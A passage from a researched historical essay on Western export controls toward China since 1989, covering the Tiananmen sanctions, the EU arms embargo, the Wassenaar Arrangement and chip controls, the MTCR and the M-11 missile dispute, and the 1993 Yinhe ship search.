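On the night of 3 June 1989, Chinese troops advancing on Tiananmen Square in Beijing opened fire on protesters and bystanders, killing at least several hundred people. Western governments had been loosening their export controls on China for most of the decade, but within weeks they tightened them again. Most of their economic sanctions lasted only a few years, but the restrictions on weapons remained. After CoCom closed in 1994, its members set up a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia but not China.

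### The sanctions and what became of them

President George H. W. Bush stopped arms sales and military exchanges on 5 June. In February 1990 Congress wrote a longer list of sanctions into law in section 902 of a State Department funding act. The table lists the American measures described in *China*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, together with the European ones.

| Measure | What happened to it |
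|---|---|
| US licences for weapons and other military items | Still suspended, with some exceptions |
| US licences for police equipment | Still suspended |
| US licences for satellites to be launched in China | Presidents granted waivers in the 1990s; Congress made this harder in 1998 and banned satellite exports to China in 2013 |
| US military exchanges | Resumed in 1993 |
| US civilian nuclear cooperation | Began in March 1998 |
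| US government finance for trade and investment | Partly restored |
| US support for World Bank loans to China | Resumed gradually from 1990 |
| European arms embargo | Still in force |
| European limits on ministerial contacts, new aid projects and export credit | Governments lifted most of them in October 1990 |

The suspension of military licences covered helicopters and helicopter parts (Congressional Research Service, 2005). China, which had bought two dozen American S-70 helicopters in 1984, immediately lost access to spare parts from the manufacturer.

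Section 902 allows the president to end a suspension by reporting to Congress either that China has made progress on political reform or that ending it is in the American national interest. President Clinton used the second option, which requires nothing of China, to end a suspension of military export licences in June 1995 (White House, *Terminating a Suspension of Export to the People's Republic China*, 1995). American companies needed waivers to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap. In 1998 Congress began to require a detailed justification for each satellite waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

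The 1989 sanctions were only partly responsible for the long delay in nuclear cooperation. President Reagan sent the US-China nuclear cooperation agreement to Congress in July 1985, and Congress required the president to certify several points about non-proliferation before cooperation could begin. No president had done so by June 1989. The sanctions then added another required certification (Congressional Research Service, 2015), and the agreement took effect almost thirteen years after Reagan submitted it.

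### Europe's one-sentence arms embargo

The heads of government of what is now the European Union met as the European Council in Madrid on 27 June 1989. They condemned the "brutal repression taking place in China" and listed several sanctions (European Council, 1989). In one sentence, they called on member states to interrupt military cooperation with China and stop trading arms with it. That sentence did not define arms, list any exceptions or set an end date.

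In 1989 the member states had no common arms export policy to fill these gaps. According to GRIP's *China*, an entry in a Belgian research institute's embargo database, the member states have never agreed on what the embargo covers, and each government still interprets it for itself. Within months of the Madrid declaration, the Dutch government had read it strictly and frozen more kinds of cooperation than its partners had.

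SIPRI's *EU arms embargo on China* singles out Britain and France for their different approaches to the embargo. In 1995 the British government said it would not sell China lethal weapons, military aircraft, warships, armoured vehicles or anything China might use for internal repression. This did not rule out military electronics, and a British company sold China airborne radars the following year. Under a 1980 licence, France let Chinese factories keep building a French-designed helicopter that the Chinese armed forces used widely.

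In late 2003 President Jacques Chirac of France and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder of Germany began campaigning to end the EU arms embargo on China. They argued that it insulted a country that Europe now called a strategic partner, and that the EU's 1998 Code of Conduct on Arms Exports would still prevent dangerous sales. In December 2004 EU leaders said they were willing to work towards lifting the embargo, and many diplomats expected a decision by June 2005.

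The plan failed because lifting the embargo required unanimity, and in early 2005 several governments became less willing to agree. Some wanted China to improve its human rights record first. The United States objected that European technology could help China in a war over Taiwan that American forces might have to fight. In February the House of Representatives condemned the plan by 411 votes to 3, and members of Congress threatened to restrict European companies' access to American defence technology. In March China passed a law authorising "non-peaceful means" to prevent Taiwan's formal independence. The law made it much harder to dismiss the embargo as a relic of 1989. Schröder lost office that autumn, and his successor, Angela Merkel, did not support lifting the embargo.

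The assurance about the Code of Conduct was also weak. Grimmett told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *The Lifting of the EU Arms Embargo on China* that the code was not legally binding either. *The 1989 China Arms Ban*, from the British think tank the Foreign Policy Centre, blamed a Congress hostile to China over human rights, Taiwan and the trade deficit, and an administration that would not use political capital to change Congress's mind. The paper still assumed that the ban would be lifted. The EU Sanctions Map's *Specific restrictive measures in relation to the events at the Tiananmen Square* still listed the ban in August 2026.

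European governments imposed the embargo to punish the Chinese government for killing its own citizens, but by 2005 its most powerful defenders mainly wanted to keep military technology from a possible enemy. Chinese officials who describe the embargo as technology denial are therefore roughly right about why it has lasted, though that was not its original purpose.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to close the committee, and confirmed the decision in March 1994 at a meeting in Wassenaar, near The Hague. Until they could agree on a successor, they kept CoCom's lists as the basis for their national controls. In December 1995 they and eleven other states, including Russia, settled the outline of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and thirty-three governments approved its founding document in July 1996. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*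 points out that the controls on chipmaking equipment passed from CoCom into the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Wassenaar has one list for weapons, with 22 categories, and another for dual-use goods, with nine. Members promise not to make exports that they themselves judge would contribute to instability. They gave up CoCom's veto over individual sales partly because they no longer agreed on an enemy. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports an informal understanding that sales to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea deserve special scrutiny. China was not among the four. Members did not fully agree even on these countries, since Russia's representative told the auditors that his government considered Iran a "normal country".

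A new member must make or export arms or relevant industrial goods, enforce fully effective export controls, and respect the main non-proliferation agreements. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* lists these as the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the MTCR and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their arms sales. Russia had been CoCom's main target, but the founders wanted it to join because it had huge stocks of Soviet weapons to sell. Russia first had to promise the United States that it would sign no new arms contracts with Iran.

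China also exported arms and had joined the NPT in 1992, but the founders did not include it. Western governments had imposed their arms embargoes only a few years earlier, and Washington suspected China of selling missile technology to Pakistan. The criteria alone do not explain admission, because members can apply them flexibly. In 2017 they admitted India, which has never joined the NPT.

Russia became China's main foreign arms supplier despite belonging to the Wassenaar Arrangement. During the 1990s it sold China fighter aircraft, submarines and destroyers. The arrangement allowed these sales because each member decides for itself what to export, so it did little to reinforce the American and European embargoes.

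### Did China apply?

Chinese government documents indicate that China never formally applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China is not a member and has held five rounds of talks with the group, in April 2004, May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008, but does not mention an application. Another ministry page (2010) says that China had joined the NSG and "formally applied" to the MTCR, but reports only "contact and exchanges" with Wassenaar.

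*China's Export Controls* (2021), a government white paper issued that December and published by China Daily, makes the same distinction. It says that the MTCR talks focused on China's accession, while the Wassenaar talks covered the principles of export control, the control lists, and good practice in controlling conventional arms and dual-use goods. It still counts five rounds of talks with Wassenaar, so China and Wassenaar apparently held no more between 2008 and 2021.

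China may have held back from applying because it expected a refusal. Any member could have blocked it, and its MTCR application had already stalled. It might also have had trouble meeting the standard for export controls. In 2010 the Foreign Ministry said that China's controls on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile goods were basically in line with those of the supplier regimes, but it made no such claim about conventional arms and the related dual-use goods, which Wassenaar covers. The founders left China out when they chose the first members, but after that China stayed outside a group that probably would not have admitted it.

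### The "N-2" rule

Chinese writers on the chip industry often say that Wassenaar members follow an "N-2" rule, selling China only equipment that is at least two generations behind the newest chipmaking technology (N).

The limits in the Wassenaar lists stay fixed until members change them, whereas an N-2 limit would move forward with each new generation. The claim most likely comes from a US government practice that GAO's auditors uncovered. In March 2001 a Commerce Department undersecretary and a senior Pentagon official told the auditors that the United States used its export licences to keep China's chip industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial factories. No regulation mentioned this practice. When GAO described it in a draft report, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State replied that it was not American policy. But in its detailed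 comments, the Commerce Department said that certain exports "are limited to two generations behind state-of-the-art levels".

The president of the American chip industry's trade association also described the practice at a public hearing in January 2002, so Chinese companies could easily have heard of it, or inferred it from what suppliers would sell them. The N-2 claim has a real basis, but only one of the more than thirty governments it covers is known to have had the alleged aim.

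The practice was also quite different from both the published limits and the actual sales. Engineers at the time measured a generation by the size of the smallest features on a chip, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The table shows how many generations separated each standard from the best commercial factories of 2001–02.

| Standard in 2001–02 | Feature size in microns | Generations behind |
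|---|---|---|
| Best commercial factories | 0.13 | 0 |
| China's most advanced factories | 0.18 | 1 |
| N-2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Limit in the Wassenaar and American control lists | 0.50 | 4 |
| Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies | 0.70 | 5 |

The Wassenaar limit only determined which equipment sales governments had to examine, and they approved most of them. If members had refused every sale above the limit, China would have been four generations behind, considerably more than the two generations required by the U.S. practice known as N-2. GAO found that American, European and Japanese authorities were all licensing equipment at least two generations more advanced than the limit. Some of it let Chinese factories get within two generations of the leaders, contrary to the U.S. practice.

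From fiscal year 1997 to 2000, the US government approved 64.6 percent of applications to sell China chipmaking equipment and 78.3 percent of those for materials. It reviewed almost $1.6 billion of proposed sales and formally refused about half a percent of that value. The remaining applications probably include many that companies withdrew or officials returned without a decision. Licences often limited what kinds of chips a factory could make and who could buy them, but American officials in China had not checked any of this equipment in five years. The Chinese government decided when such checks could take place.

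American refusals had little effect when other Wassenaar members were willing to sell. In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped the American company Emcore from selling a research institute in Hebei a machine for making specialised chips used in missiles and satellites. The German company Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent machine, and Washington could only protest to the German government. In 2001 the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC grew tired of waiting for an American licence for a machine that makes the master patterns for chips, and bought a Swedish one instead. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced American model to SMIC.

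*What Is the "Wassenaar Arrangement"?* (Li, 2022), a Chinese explainer in the Global Times, says that the United States completely controls the arrangement, though it acknowledges that members make their own licensing decisions. That claim of control is hard to reconcile with GAO's statement that the United States was the only member concerned about Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment.

Meanwhile, the permissive licensing helped China close most of the gap in chip production. In 1986 Chinese factories made chips with 5-micron features while American factories had reached 1 micron, a gap of seven to ten years. By 2002 GAO put the gap at two years or less. The Pentagon disputed this, citing a study based on 1997 data, but GAO had collected its figures from the factories in 2001. In a 2008 update, GAO still placed China one generation behind and found that its leading chipmakers continued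 to depend on American, European and Japanese equipment.

The claim has since grown, though the newer version concerns American restrictions rather than Wassenaar. Che reports in *US wants China's chip industry 5 generations behind cutting edge* that Gerald Yin, the head of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, said at a 2023 conference that new American restrictions revealed an intention to keep China five generations behind.

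### Russia's veto and the smaller groups

Wassenaar members continued to update the controls on chip technology, and in December 2019 they added software for designing the masks used in advanced chipmaking and technology for finishing large silicon wafers. In *Reflections on China's Semiconductor Industry under the Adjusted Wassenaar Arrangement*, Zhang Qian (2020) argued that the new controls were bound to affect China's chip industry, which relied heavily on imports for its high-end products.

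Two years later members added design software for a new type of transistor that allows chips to shrink further. They also relaxed controls on some high-performance computers and car radars. Members report approvals of exports to outsiders only after granting them, and only for the more sensitive goods. Shen (2022), in *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates Its Export Restrictions*, incorrectly told readers of a Chinese electronics newspaper that members must notify each other before they export listed goods to outsiders.

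Russia invaded Ukraine two months after the 2021 changes. Most other Wassenaar members have since imposed severe export controls on Russia, but Russia remains a full member and can block any change to the lists. Members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot say how often it has done so. The existing lists still apply, and members may control additional goods under their own laws. In 2025, for example, the European Union added quantum computers and several kinds of chipmaking equipment to its own list without waiting for Wassenaar to list them.

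A much smaller group of countries can restrict chipmaking equipment effectively, because a few countries make nearly all of the most advanced machines. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The United States consulted its allies before introducing much broader controls in October 2022, but at first it acted alone. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this "a major diplomatic gamble", since foreign competitors could have taken the sales that American companies lost, as Aixtron had in 1998. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar restrictions in early 2023, though the three governments did not publish their agreement.

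In its December 2024 rules, the United States also offered countries such as Japan and the Netherlands exemptions from some American licence requirements if they adopted matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

These arrangements resemble CHINCOM more than Wassenaar, since a few allies are again coordinating controls aimed mainly at China. In its 2021 white paper, China asked for export control groups to be "just and open" and to broaden their membership. Joining Wassenaar might have given China a say over the shared lists, but it would still have had no say over what the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agree among themselves.

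## The Missile Technology Control Regime

The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement left China out and asked little of it. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also began without China, but the United States pressed Beijing for more than a decade to follow the regime's rules as a non-member, and punished Chinese companies for breaking them.

The United States opened talks on missile exports with the other G7 governments in 1982. The seven (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan) announced the MTCR on 16 April 1987. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* explains that governments came to see the spread of missiles as more like the spread of the nuclear weapons that missiles might carry, although they could have thought of missiles as conventional weapons, like fighter aircraft.

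### The 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre rule

MTCR members follow common guidelines and control the goods on a shared list, called the annex. Category I of the annex covers complete missiles, rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km. It also covers their main subsystems and the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive goods, mostly components, materials and propellants.

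Under the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" to all Category I exports, whatever their purpose. They may approve these exports only on "rare occasions", after the buyer's government gives binding assurances, and they may not export production facilities at all. They usually have more freedom over Category II goods. In January 1993 the members extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any size that they believed a buyer intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

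The guidelines exclude manned aircraft. They also leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

### Why the M-11 was hard to classify

A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a seller could avoid the 300 km limit by quoting the range with a heavy one. The Missile Technology Control Regime's annex therefore requires governments to consider how far a buyer could trade payload for range. The South African Government has published the wording of this rule, and the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) still contains it.

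The M-11 is the export version of a Chinese truck-launched missile. CSIS's *DF-11* lists its payload as 500 to 800 kg and its range as 280 to 300 km. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the version China sold to Pakistan had a range of at most 295 km because of the MTCR.

A rough calculation shows why the payload mattered. Suppose an M-11 weighs 3,800 kg at launch, including an 800 kg payload and 2,300 kg of fuel, and flies 280 km. It weighs 1,500 kg once the fuel is gone. With a 500 kg payload, the two weights fall to 3,500 kg and 1,200 kg. A rocket's final speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of its starting weight divided by its final weight, so the lighter missile is faster by a factor of

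ln(3,500 / 1,200) ÷ ln(3,800 / 1,500) ≈ 1.15

A short-range missile's range grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the range increases by about a third, to 370 km. The fuel weight is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. But any fuel weight between 2,000 and 2,500 kg gives a range of about 360 to 380 km.

The M-11 belonged in Category I if it could carry 800 kg for 280 km, but fell just short if it could carry only 500 kg that far. The US government held that it belonged in Category I, although in late 1992 some American officials argued that China might have modified the missiles in Pakistan to comply.

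### Sanctions and promises, 1991 to 2002

China made four main commitments on missile exports, each as part of a bargain with Washington or shortly before a summit.

| Date | What China gave | What it received | Later American complaint | Later Chinese complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to March 1992 | A promise to observe the MTCR guidelines | An end to the sanctions of June 1991 | China delivered M-11s or their parts to Pakistan | The United States sold F-16 fighters to Taiwan |
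| October 1994 | A signed promise not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | An end to the sanctions of August 1993 | Chinese companies supplied missile parts and helped Pakistan build a missile factory | American missile defences could protect Taiwan |
| November 2000 | A promise not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export controls | A waiver of sanctions for past transfers, and a fresh look at satellite exports | Chinese companies kept sending missile parts to Pakistan | Arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation" |
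| August 2002 | Missile export regulations and a control list | American praise, but no relief from the latest sanctions | China enforced the rules poorly | Arms sales to Taiwan continued |

The first dispute began in April 1991, when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had seen M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan. In June the United States stopped exports to China of fast computers, missile technology and satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. It named two state companies: China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold satellite launches, and CPMIEC, which sold missiles.

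Satellite launches earned China money and prestige, so the ban gave Washington considerable leverage. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* (1998) explains that a missile sanction could stop a satellite sale because the State Department still treated a missile-related part as missile technology even inside a commercial satellite.

Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing that November, the most senior American official to do so publicly since the 1989 killings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Baker told reporters, with no Chinese official present, that China intended to observe the guidelines. He said the Americans understood this to cover the M-11 and the longer-range M-9 missiles. A Chinese spokesman said only that China "may consider" observing them. The United States asked for written confirmation, and Foreign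 Minister Qian Qichen sent a letter on 1 February 1992 that neither government published. China's public statements never named the M-11, so each government could later insist on its own version of the promise.

*China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) reports that China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992. China and Pakistan denied it. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on Pakistan's defence ministry and 11 Chinese organisations, but only for transferring missile equipment. A finding that China had sent complete missiles would have triggered harsher penalties under American law, and the administration did not make that finding until 2000.

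The American satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied hard against the 1993 sanctions, and within days officials offered to negotiate a way out. Washington's eagerness to resume the trade suggests that holding back China's space industry was not its main aim.

The 1994 agreement settled the argument over the M-11. China accepted that the limit applied to missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, whatever warhead they carried. China's specific promise covered complete missiles, although the sanctions had concerned parts and technology. Both governments also reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines, which do cover technology. But a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the State Department had said China accepted the guidelines but not the annex, which lists the controlled parts. China could therefore stop selling missiles and still help Pakistan make its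 own.

China's promise of November 2000 did not last long either. In early 2001 the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. The United States imposed sanctions on the company that September, and these again stopped satellite exports to all of China. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in February 2002 that China should stop "grandfathering" contracts it had signed before the promise.

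China had gained little from the 2000 bargain. The United States had agreed only to resume processing satellite applications, without promising to approve any, and the Congressional Research Service (2003) found that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000.

China published its missile export regulations on 25 August 2002, just before a senior American diplomat arrived to prepare for a presidential summit. Their control list was a forerunner of China's broader 2020 export control law. The Arms Control Association (2005) judged the list virtually identical to the MTCR annex, but found that Chinese officials took a very narrow view of which civilian goods had military uses, especially in exports to countries such as Iran. Kan points out that the regulations also lacked the strong presumption against Category I exports, which is the MTCR's main rule.

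*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) concludes that American pressure changed China's nuclear exports much more than its missile exports. Medeiros argues that years of high-level bargaining taught Chinese officials to see some of their promises as political, and to link compliance to the general state of relations with Washington. China's complaints about Taiwan fit this argument well. In 1998, China reportedly offered to stop missile sales to Iran if the United States would refuse to sell missile defences to Taiwan, but the two governments reached no agreement.

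### Missiles and fighter aircraft

China complained that the MTCR's founders had not invited it to help write the guidelines. It also disputed that missiles were more dangerous than aircraft, which the regime did not restrict.

Saudi Arabia's purchases gave some support to the comparison, since the Saudis seem to have treated Chinese missiles as a substitute for American aircraft. In 1987 China secretly sold them an estimated 36 CSS-2 missiles, with a range of at least 2,500 km, for $3 billion to $3.5 billion. The Saudis had reportedly approached China after President Reagan failed to persuade Congress to let them have more than 60 American F-15 fighters.

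On 2 September 1992, six months after lifting the first missile sanctions, President Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan. An F-16 can carry several tonnes of bombs further than an M-11 missile can carry its warhead, and it can be used again. The sale did not break MTCR rules, which do not cover piloted aircraft. China had a stronger case under the US-China communiqué of 17 August 1982, in which the United States had said it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan.

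China responded to the American F-16 sale by suspending its part in talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council on arms sales to the Middle East. It had already refused in May to discuss missiles there. The M-11 delivery came two months after the F-16 announcement, but Kan thinks China had probably planned it before the American sale and not as further retaliation. Pakistan had reportedly ordered the missiles in 1988.

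The case for treating missiles differently from aircraft was reasonable. Many countries could shoot down aircraft, but none of the likely targets had a reliable defence against ballistic missiles. A government that feared a missile attack might therefore destroy its neighbour's missiles first. Israel appeared to threaten such a strike in 1988, after it learned of the Saudi purchase.

Still, the distinction between missiles and combat aircraft suited the countries that made it. MTCR members sold many of the world's best combat aircraft, while China had few that could compete but several missiles that foreign governments wanted. A rule covering both would have cost the members far more in lost sales.

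China also passed up a chance to influence the MTCR's rules as a member. The Clinton administration encouraged it to join, but at the 1998 summit in Beijing, China said only that it was "actively studying" the idea.

### The failed application of 2004

China applied to join the MTCR in July 2004. Admission requires the agreement of all existing members, who did not reach it when they met in Seoul that October. At their next meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, they decided not to take up the question of China's membership.

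American and British officials told the Arms Control Association that the obstacle was China's enforcement of its export controls. Britain and Russia gave China more credit for progress than the United States did, but the members agreed that China still needed to do much more. The refusal was therefore not simply an American veto, though the United States supplied much of the evidence.

That evidence came mostly from intelligence reports and sanctions notices. The CIA reported that in the second half of 2003 Chinese organisations helped Pakistan move towards mass production of short-range missiles and develop longer-range ones. In 2003 and 2004 the United States repeatedly imposed sanctions on NORINCO, a large state arms company, some of them for supplying missile technology to Iran. In December 2004, while the application was still pending, it penalised both NORINCO and China Great Wall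 over transfers to Iran.

The notices seldom described the goods in enough detail for outsiders to check the claims, and some did not name the country that received them. But the number of notices is hard to dismiss, especially as American prosecutors later made more specific allegations against Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also known as Karl Lee. Washington sanctioned him or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 for helping Iran's missile programme. In 2014 it offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, but China did not arrest him.

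It is less clear how much Chinese leaders knew. The head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency told senators in 2004 that "in some cases" companies had acted without the government's knowledge, which suggests that it knew in other cases. A US intelligence report covering 2011 described the organisations supplying Pakistan as mainly private.

Sanctions changed some companies' behaviour. By 2006 several, including NORINCO and China Great Wall, were seeking American training in export controls, and in 2008 the United States lifted its sanctions on China Great Wall. But in 2011 NORINCO, CPMIEC and another company tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya despite a UN embargo.

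China's record gave the members a good reason to refuse it membership, but they had other reasons too. American critics warned that membership would protect China from some US sanctions, give it access to shared intelligence and let it obstruct decisions. Some supporters thought China would cooperate more if it helped draw up the rules, and China had been making a similar argument.

### American drones

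The annex puts large drones in the same category as missiles. This became awkward for the United States once its partners wanted to buy its armed drones, because many of those drones could exceed the Category I limits.

China could sell drones without following the members' presumption against such exports. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an American research organisation that promotes air power, argued that China was exploiting American restraint for commercial and political gain, and asked Congress to define drones as aircraft. The argument had some merit, although Chinese drones such as the CH-4 carried less than 500 kg and would have fallen outside Category I anyway.

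Members can change the annex only by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The United States had tried to reform the drone rules within the MTCR, but in July 2020 it changed its own interpretation of them instead. It would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if their top speed was below 800 km/h, a speed most large cruise missiles exceed. Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the policy, presented it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) as a national approach to applying the presumption of denial. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that critics thought the change might weaken the regime by giving other governments more ways around the rules.

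In January 2025 the Biden administration relaxed its policy on missiles and space rockets, allowing officials to consider Category I exports case by case for certain close partners with strong export controls. That September the Trump administration decided to review sales of large military drones much as it reviewed sales of fighter aircraft.

It is reasonable to treat a slow drone more like an aircraft than a ballistic missile, because it can return to base and air defences can shoot it down. But the United States had sanctioned Chinese organisations over the M-11 when China interpreted the limits more favourably to its exports. Under American law, such sanctions largely do not apply to exports that MTCR members have authorised, and China had no comparable power to penalise the United States for changing its interpretation. The United States did at least announce its changes openly, whereas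 China denied sending M-11s to Pakistan.

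## The search of the ship Yinhe

In August 1993, while preparing the missile sanctions, the United States also accused China of shipping ingredients for poison gas to Iran on the Yinhe ("Milky Way"), a container ship of the state-owned China Ocean Shipping Company. American officials said the ship was carrying thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make mustard gas or nerve gas. Both chemicals also have civilian uses. Inspectors opened every container and found neither chemical.

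### The first American inquiries

Van Heijst's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018) contains excerpts from a 2001 oral history interview with John Tkacik, who in 1993 was the chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau. He and his colleagues there thought the intelligence about the ship was "solid gold", and it went into the president's daily briefing. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, was determined to keep the cargo from reaching Iran and was rumored to be planning to stop the ship at sea.

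The CIA feared that if Washington told Beijing which ship it suspected, someone would get rid of the evidence. American diplomats therefore first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry, in general terms, whether Chinese law forbade such a sale. An official replied the next day that it did. Tkacik believed this was Sha Zukang, later China's negotiator on the test ban. Washington did not identify the ship until it had left Chinese ports.

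In Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list, bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The containers in the hold were packed too tightly for anyone to open the doors, so the officers shone their torches down and gave up without seeing what was in the suspect one. At the next stop, Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship for the 12 hours it spent in port.

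Tkacik was speaking eight years later and got some dates wrong. For example, he put the Jakarta stop in late August, when the ship had already been near the Persian Gulf for weeks.

### Three weeks at sea

| Date in 1993 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | The Yinhe leaves Dalian in north-east China; the United States starts tracking it |
| Early August | Washington quietly asks China to turn the ship around; China denies that the chemicals are on board |
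| 7–8 August | China makes the dispute public and accuses the United States of bullying |
| 9 August | American officials name the two chemicals |
| 18 August | The press reports a Chinese offer to allow a check at Dubai |
| 20 August | A supply ship brings the crew fresh water and food |
| 23 August | Officials in Washington say an agreement on inspection is close |
| 27 August | The Yinhe docks at Dammam in Saudi Arabia |
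| 2 September | China says the search of the Iran-bound cargo has found nothing; Washington says the inspection is unfinished |
| 4 September | China, Saudi Arabia and the United States sign a joint report that clears the ship |
| 5 September | Chinese demands for an apology and $13 million appear in the press |

American officials expressed no doubt in public. One intelligence official said that "tens of tons" of the chemicals were on their way to Iran's chemical weapons plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993). Mike McCurry, the State Department's spokesman, called the shipment a clear violation of international agreements on chemical weapons. His claim was doubtful even if the chemicals were on board, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China and Iran had signed that January, did not come into force until 1997.

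China said the ship was carrying stationery, metals and machine parts, which it would unload at Dubai for shipment to Iran. President Jiang Zemin told American congressmen that the ship carried no banned chemicals, The Independent reported. But several Gulf states refused to let the ship dock, and it spent 24 days in international waters.

Beijing blamed the United States for the delay. Washington replied that its navy had not interfered with the ship, which may have been literally true. The Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993) attributed the ports' reluctance to American diplomatic pressure and the publicity. American diplomats were also looking for a Gulf state that would let the ship dock for an inspection. The United States had no right under international law to board it on the high seas, so it needed a willing port and China's consent.

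### The inspection at Dammam

Saudi Arabia offered to act as a neutral third party. It was on good terms with Washington and had bought missiles from China a few years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) described a plan for Saudi officials to direct the search. American spokesmen avoided calling the arrangement a "deal", apparently because China did not consider its shipping a matter for negotiation with the United States.

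Seventeen Chinese and two Saudi officials boarded first. Chinese and Saudi officials then carried out the main inspection, consulting American experts. Only 24 to 26 of the ship's roughly 600 containers were thought to be going to Iran, but the inspectors eventually searched every container on board. Tkacik recalled that about 23 people from the CIA attended and that the Americans went straight to the suspect container. It held toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods.

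The State Department admitted on 4 September that the search had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals aboard that ship". According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, McCurry thanked China for its help and called the inconvenience "unfortunate", but did not apologise. He said the original information came from "a number of credible sources", which he did not identify. The United States never paid the compensation.

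### How the mistake may have happened

Some American officials said privately that the chemicals had been on the ship when it left China, and that someone had then unloaded them or dumped them at sea. One explained that nobody could track a ship minute by minute. A commentary in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*, pointed out that the US navy had kept the Yinhe under close surveillance and that the officials offered no evidence. The crew would also have had to remove tens of tons of chemicals from a tightly packed ship without the watching Americans noticing.

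By 1997 the official explanation was more modest. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the United States had information that the goods "were intended to be loaded" and had assumed they were loaded. He still thought the intelligence agencies had done a good job and that the Chinese had "lucked out". He offered to explain further, but only in a closed session.

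Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford University, had given a compatible account in 1994. He said the two chemicals were on the ship's initial cargo list, but Chinese customs restricted them. He thought Beijing knew nothing about the shipment until it intercepted an American intelligence report.

Other Americans suspected a trap. Tkacik thought China might have fed false information to American intelligence, though he could never decide between that and bad luck. James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, was sure. "We took it right to the top and fell right into their trap," he said in the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*. No evidence for this theory has become public, and China's behaviour in August fits it poorly. A source familiar with Beijing's position told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials had needed time to find out what the ship was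 carrying, which they would already have known if they had planned a trap.

The most likely explanation is that someone ordered or booked the chemicals but they never reached the ship. That would explain both the American confidence and the toys. But Einhorn was defending his own government's intelligence, and the original reports are still secret.

### From press campaign to national grievance

China immediately used the result to criticize the United States. The Foreign Ministry called it a "self-styled world cop", and the People's Daily ran a front-page editorial about pressure on sovereign states based on "unfounded intelligence reports". According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*, Chinese officials deliberately used the same words to describe the American claims about the Yinhe and about M-11 missile parts in Pakistan, implying that if American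 intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles too. Beijing was also bidding for the 2000 Olympic Games and resented that both accusations came a few weeks before the vote.

Jiang's policy was milder than the editorials. He responded to the incident with a sixteen-character formula for dealing with Washington: build confidence, avoid trouble, expand cooperation and avoid confrontation. Hardliners and some military officials thought this was weak.

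Chinese resentment over the Yinhe search outlasted Jiang's formula. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The American political scientist Joseph Fewsmith told a House of Representatives hearing that month that people in China had repeatedly cited the Yinhe as a case of American bullying. Joseph Cheng and Ngok King-lun, who studied Chinese reactions to the collision, found that officials and the public saw the two incidents in much the same way.

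### The GPS story and BeiDou

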